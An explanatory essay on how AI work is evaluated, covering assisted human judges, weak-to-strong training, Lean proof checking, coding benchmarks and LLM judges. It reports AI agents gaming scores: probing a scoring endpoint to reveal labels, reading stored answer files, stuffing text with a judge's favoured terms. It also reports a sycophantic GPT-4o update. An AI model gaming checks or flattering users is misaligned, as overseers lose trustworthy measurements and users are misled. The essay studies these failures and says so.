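In one experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The participants first gave their own view, then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

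The guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants could have done as well by accepting every answer without doing any research.

After the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

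The faulty program shows how honest research can have this effect. Someone could test it on ten lists that each contain a positive number, and it would pass every time. That would seem reassuring, but the program would pass whether or not it handled lists of only negative numbers correctly. Useful research has to test cases where a wrong answer would be noticeable. Experts thought that on average only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 had been wrong.

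Recchia and colleagues also questioned an encouraging 2022 result in which people talking with a language model answered questions better than either did alone. Such an improvement can occur even if nobody catches a mistake they couldn't have caught without the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 70. A model gets 75 right: 30 of those 40 and 45 of the other 60. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 85.

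The person has accepted all 15 of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer, even though the result looks like successful oversight. If a better model gets all 40 of the familiar questions right and 55 of the others, the person and the model together score 95, the same as the model alone, and the person catches none of its five mistakes.

In the 2022 data on factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were right most often when they sent none. This fits a strategy of answering on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, although harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear in a reading task where people had too little time to read the story and so rarely knew the answer. Deferring can't explain the improvement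 on that task.

The confirmation bias study tested simple forms of help, an old model, and people without expertise. It didn't test a full debate, and experts might have found the mistakes more easily. But its comparison with accepting every answer is useful for any test of assisted judges. Kenton and colleagues' assigned consultants were wrong half the time, so accepting every answer would have scored only 50%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, accepting every answer scores 95%, and a judge has to beat that score to show that it adds anything.

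### Training a strong model on weak labels

All these methods try to improve the judge's verdicts. Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker model's flawed verdicts and see whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

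The large model might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it already knows a lot from its original training, so the labels may only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels but would score 90% after training on correct labels. The share is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A share of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and a share of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

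GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that most resembles judging. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, in image recognition, the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened.

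A newer method removes most of the teacher's mistakes before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. In one test, the teacher was a 0.6-billion-parameter model that scored 52.6% on general-knowledge questions, but about 98% of the labels the method kept were correct.

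A student with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% before this training, 87.1% after training on these labels, and 87.0% after training on correct ones. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the student had recovered (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 78%, of the gap before it saw any of the teacher's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore start their own measure at the student's score before this training. On that measure, randomly chosen weak labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement, and the trusted ones recovered 101%.

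The filter needs some correct labels to learn from. These can come from a related set of questions, but the filter worked less well when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a larger improvement on the harder task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and reached a share of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

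The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. The figure of 0.97 may therefore be too high, but cheating doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data.

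Another of the agents' best methods corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's preferences between answers. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. On Anthropic's data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to show which labels were wrong.

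## What evaluators do in working systems

Anthropic's team found that success in an experiment may not carry over to a working system, so reports from systems in use are valuable even though nobody controls the conditions. One documented case shows that something can happen, but not how often, because people mostly publish striking successes and failures. It also seldom isolates the cause, because many things differ at once.

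### Proofs that a program can check

A simple program can check some mathematical proofs, just as it can check a filled-in sudoku. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, almost always by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its checker applies a fixed set of rules and doesn't need to understand why a proof works.

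On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude, the company's AI, had found together. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

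Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took far less time than the 167 years mathematicians had spent looking for one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of several checking programs. One of them, con-leche, checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

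A checking program can have bugs, and Lean has had one that could make it accept a false statement. So the communities used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

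Some checkers gave no verdict at first. Older versions of two of them couldn't check the proof because they don't support one of the constructions it uses. A third ran out of steps on 5 of the 175,187 files, and accepted those files when Sutherland raised the limit. It is useful for an evaluator to give no verdict when it can't complete a check, whereas a language model judge that can't follow an argument will usually still give it a score.

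### Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal statement in the example covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

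People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair the example by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0, but types "less than" by accident. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement now covers no cases. It is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

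There is good reason to trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to make this proof easier. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's library proves. Sutherland confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used for the checks was identical to the official one.

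Other statements take far more work to vet. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

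This evidence is better than it sounds, because if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably leave out a group that really exists, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a mistake elsewhere, such as in the definition of a simple group, could still make the theorem easier to prove than intended. Mathematicians can let a program check the proof, but they need a good deal of expertise to check the statement.

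### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, that reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

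About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena notes. By itself, this is only weak evidence that Lean code protects against such errors, because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake. If mistakes were equally common in papers with and without code, a single mistake would still have a 55% chance of being in a paper without code. It is also unclear how many errors remain, because errors can go unnoticed in papers that nobody has read closely.

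The better reason to trust the code is that Lean won't compile a proof with a sign error in a necessary step. But Lean checks only the statements in the code. OpenAI released code with 290 theorems, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, though a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main result. In mid-November, nobody had yet run all the necessary checks on many of the papers.

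### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Software has no equally complete check. Developers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding models, works this way. A model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch that passes the project's tests.

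Such tests can reject good patches, for instance by requiring a function name or the exact wording of an error message that the task never mentions. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful in February 2026. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. Each of these faults can hide the other. If 5% of the problems have tests that no one could pass without knowing the expected patch, a model that hasn't memorised any patches can score at most 95%, and a higher score is a sign of memorisation.

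Bad patches can also pass tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote patches that the project's maintainers would have rejected. A patch may pass every test and still ignore the project's conventions, duplicate existing code, or fix a bug in one place but not in another.

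FrontierCode is an attempt to grade what maintainers care about. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks and marking criteria for their own projects, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. The grader combines tests with rubrics. A patch scores 0 if it fails a blocking criterion, meaning one whose failure would make the maintainer refuse the patch. Otherwise, the score depends on the number and weight of the criteria it meets.

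To validate the grader, Cognition tried to fool it with adversarial tests, calibrated it, and had one of its researchers review every task by hand. It also examined agents' attempts to see how often the grader accepted wrong solutions or rejected correct ones. The announcement reports the result in two different ways. In one place it says that FrontierCode wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and in another that it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Neither claim gives an absolute error rate, which would be about 4% if the other benchmark's rate was 20%, and nearly 10% if it was 50%.

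The benchmark is meant to reflect maintainers' judgments, but neither figure measures how well the grader agrees with them. A more direct check would be to have maintainers review new patches without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compare their verdicts with the grader's. The maintainers helped write the criteria, which is a good reason to expect agreement, but they may have left things out, just as an expert can when writing a rubric for a research plan.

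Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which has stricter criteria and larger tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, and Kimi K3, an open model from China, scored 17.7%. They had scored 54.6% and 44.2% on the previous version, so the gap grew from about 10 points to 28. The harder tasks and the stricter grading may each explain part of the change.

While preparing the second version of the benchmark, Cognition often found flaws in code that the projects had accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the maintainers merged. An AI agent checking the tasks found a security vulnerability in one project's code. The grader may therefore be stricter than maintainers are, which probably makes it a better measure of quality but a less direct measure of what a maintainer would merge.

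### Agents scored by a judge from their own model family

Contract review requires more judgement, because a program can't check whether an explanation of a faulty clause makes sense. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running systems built to improve their own performance on this and similar work. One model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, and the system kept the highest-scoring versions. A language model judge supplied many of the scores, and all the agents and judges came from the same model family.

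The scores often rose for the wrong reasons:

| What happened | Measured result | What a closer look found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents opened stored files that contained the answers | 47 of 47 contract cases passed | 32 of 47 passed when the agents had no access to files |
| The optimiser filled explanations with the judge's favourite terms | Pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80% | The agent was no better at finding faults |
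| The optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The judge no longer gave any usable ratings |

The second case is the same kind of reward hacking seen in the training experiments, except that here only the agent's instructions changed, not the model. The judges also made plain mistakes. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it kept using up memory until it crashed, and a human expert gave it 1. Another praised code for "defensive" error handling when the code was silently discarding its error messages.

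Two of these failures could have happened even with a perfect language model judge. In the placeholder case, an ordinary program couldn't read the judge's output and entered a 3 for every rating. This lowered the average error because the human ratings were usually close to 3. In the other case, a data-processing bug had labelled faulty contracts as acceptable, so the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the labels.

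Wahi mainly recommends treating the judge as an adviser and letting simple, fixed checks overrule it. That would stop some of these failures, but fixed checks can also be wrong. One of Wahi's checks compared the passage an agent quoted with the passage a human reviewer had marked. It divided the number of different words the two passages shared by the number of different words across both, and failed any score below 0.5. If the reviewer marked 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 15 that mattered, the score was 15/40, or 0.375, and a correct answer failed.

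Another recommended check is to include cases that an agent can pass only if it has seen the answer key. The idea came from an accident, when a faulty key for one contract case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so when agents passed all 47 cases, they had clearly seen the key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. They reveal stolen answers however the agent got them, but they don't detect an agent that has learnt to please the judge.

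Wahi acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. The test sets contain between 9 and 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code collections used to study the judge, and a model tuned to imitate the engineers rated the other 39. Wahi also reports that the system's fixed checks blocked 13 bad changes in about 50 rounds. But one of the 13 is the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says the system had promoted before a person noticed the problem.

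Some of the percentages look less impressive as counts. Having the judge write its explanation before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 to 28 of 54 collections. With the original instructions, the judge had matched 25. Wahi's best evidence of real improvement is that performance rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points (two cases) on 19 cases that the optimiser never saw. Simply repeating a run could change a result by one case.

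The report shows that these failures occur in working systems, but not how common they are. It also can't show whether using a single model family made them worse, because Wahi didn't try a judge from another family.

### An update that did well in testing

It is hard even to say what counts as success for a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

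OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It released the update based on the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

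The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. But the company had made several other changes at the same time, and thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination. Without a separate test of each change, this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

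The raters here were people, so the case provides little evidence about language model judges. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and receives warm encouragement may well click thumbs-up, but whether the advice was good depends on what happens over the following months, which the rating can't reflect. The expert testers came closer to the right verdict, perhaps because they judged the model's general behaviour across many conversations.

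OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy and be willing to block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good. A sycophancy test helps only with a fault that someone has already named. Letting testers' impressions block a release relies on human judgement to catch faults nobody has named yet, and makes it harder to say in advance what a model has to do to pass.

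### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

These cases suggest that AI might improve fastest where evaluators are most reliable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

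METR is known for measuring the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete. Its November 2026 update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. The length of task that the leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a direct test of them as judges.

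One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a score. A program can score code and much of mathematics, but nobody can quickly score the choice of a new research direction. If this is right, the quality of evaluators limits what developers can train an agent to do.

These results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. That would require measuring both kinds of task at two times, and the results on open-ended work each come from a single date. A count of useful evaluations can also miss progress, because it would stay at zero if the designs went from hopeless to nearly useful over a year.

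In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares results over time using figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based projections. But this compares real work with extrapolations from benchmarks, and real work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways besides being harder to verify. Much of the work at these companies is also programming, which often comes with tests.

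There is also some evidence against a growing gap. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, which covers design and style, rose from 45.5% in October to 49.1% in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Newsroom America also mentions an earlier METR study, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI research involves many open-ended decisions, though faster programming could explain much of the speed-up.

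The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. DeepSeek moved it for proofs written in ordinary language by training a verifier on experts' scores. FrontierCode's maintainers turned part of their judgement into criteria that a grader can apply. Both projects needed many hours of expert work, and both were in fields where experts largely agree on what is good. Progress on other open-ended tasks may depend on whether experts can agree on enough of what makes the work good to write it down.
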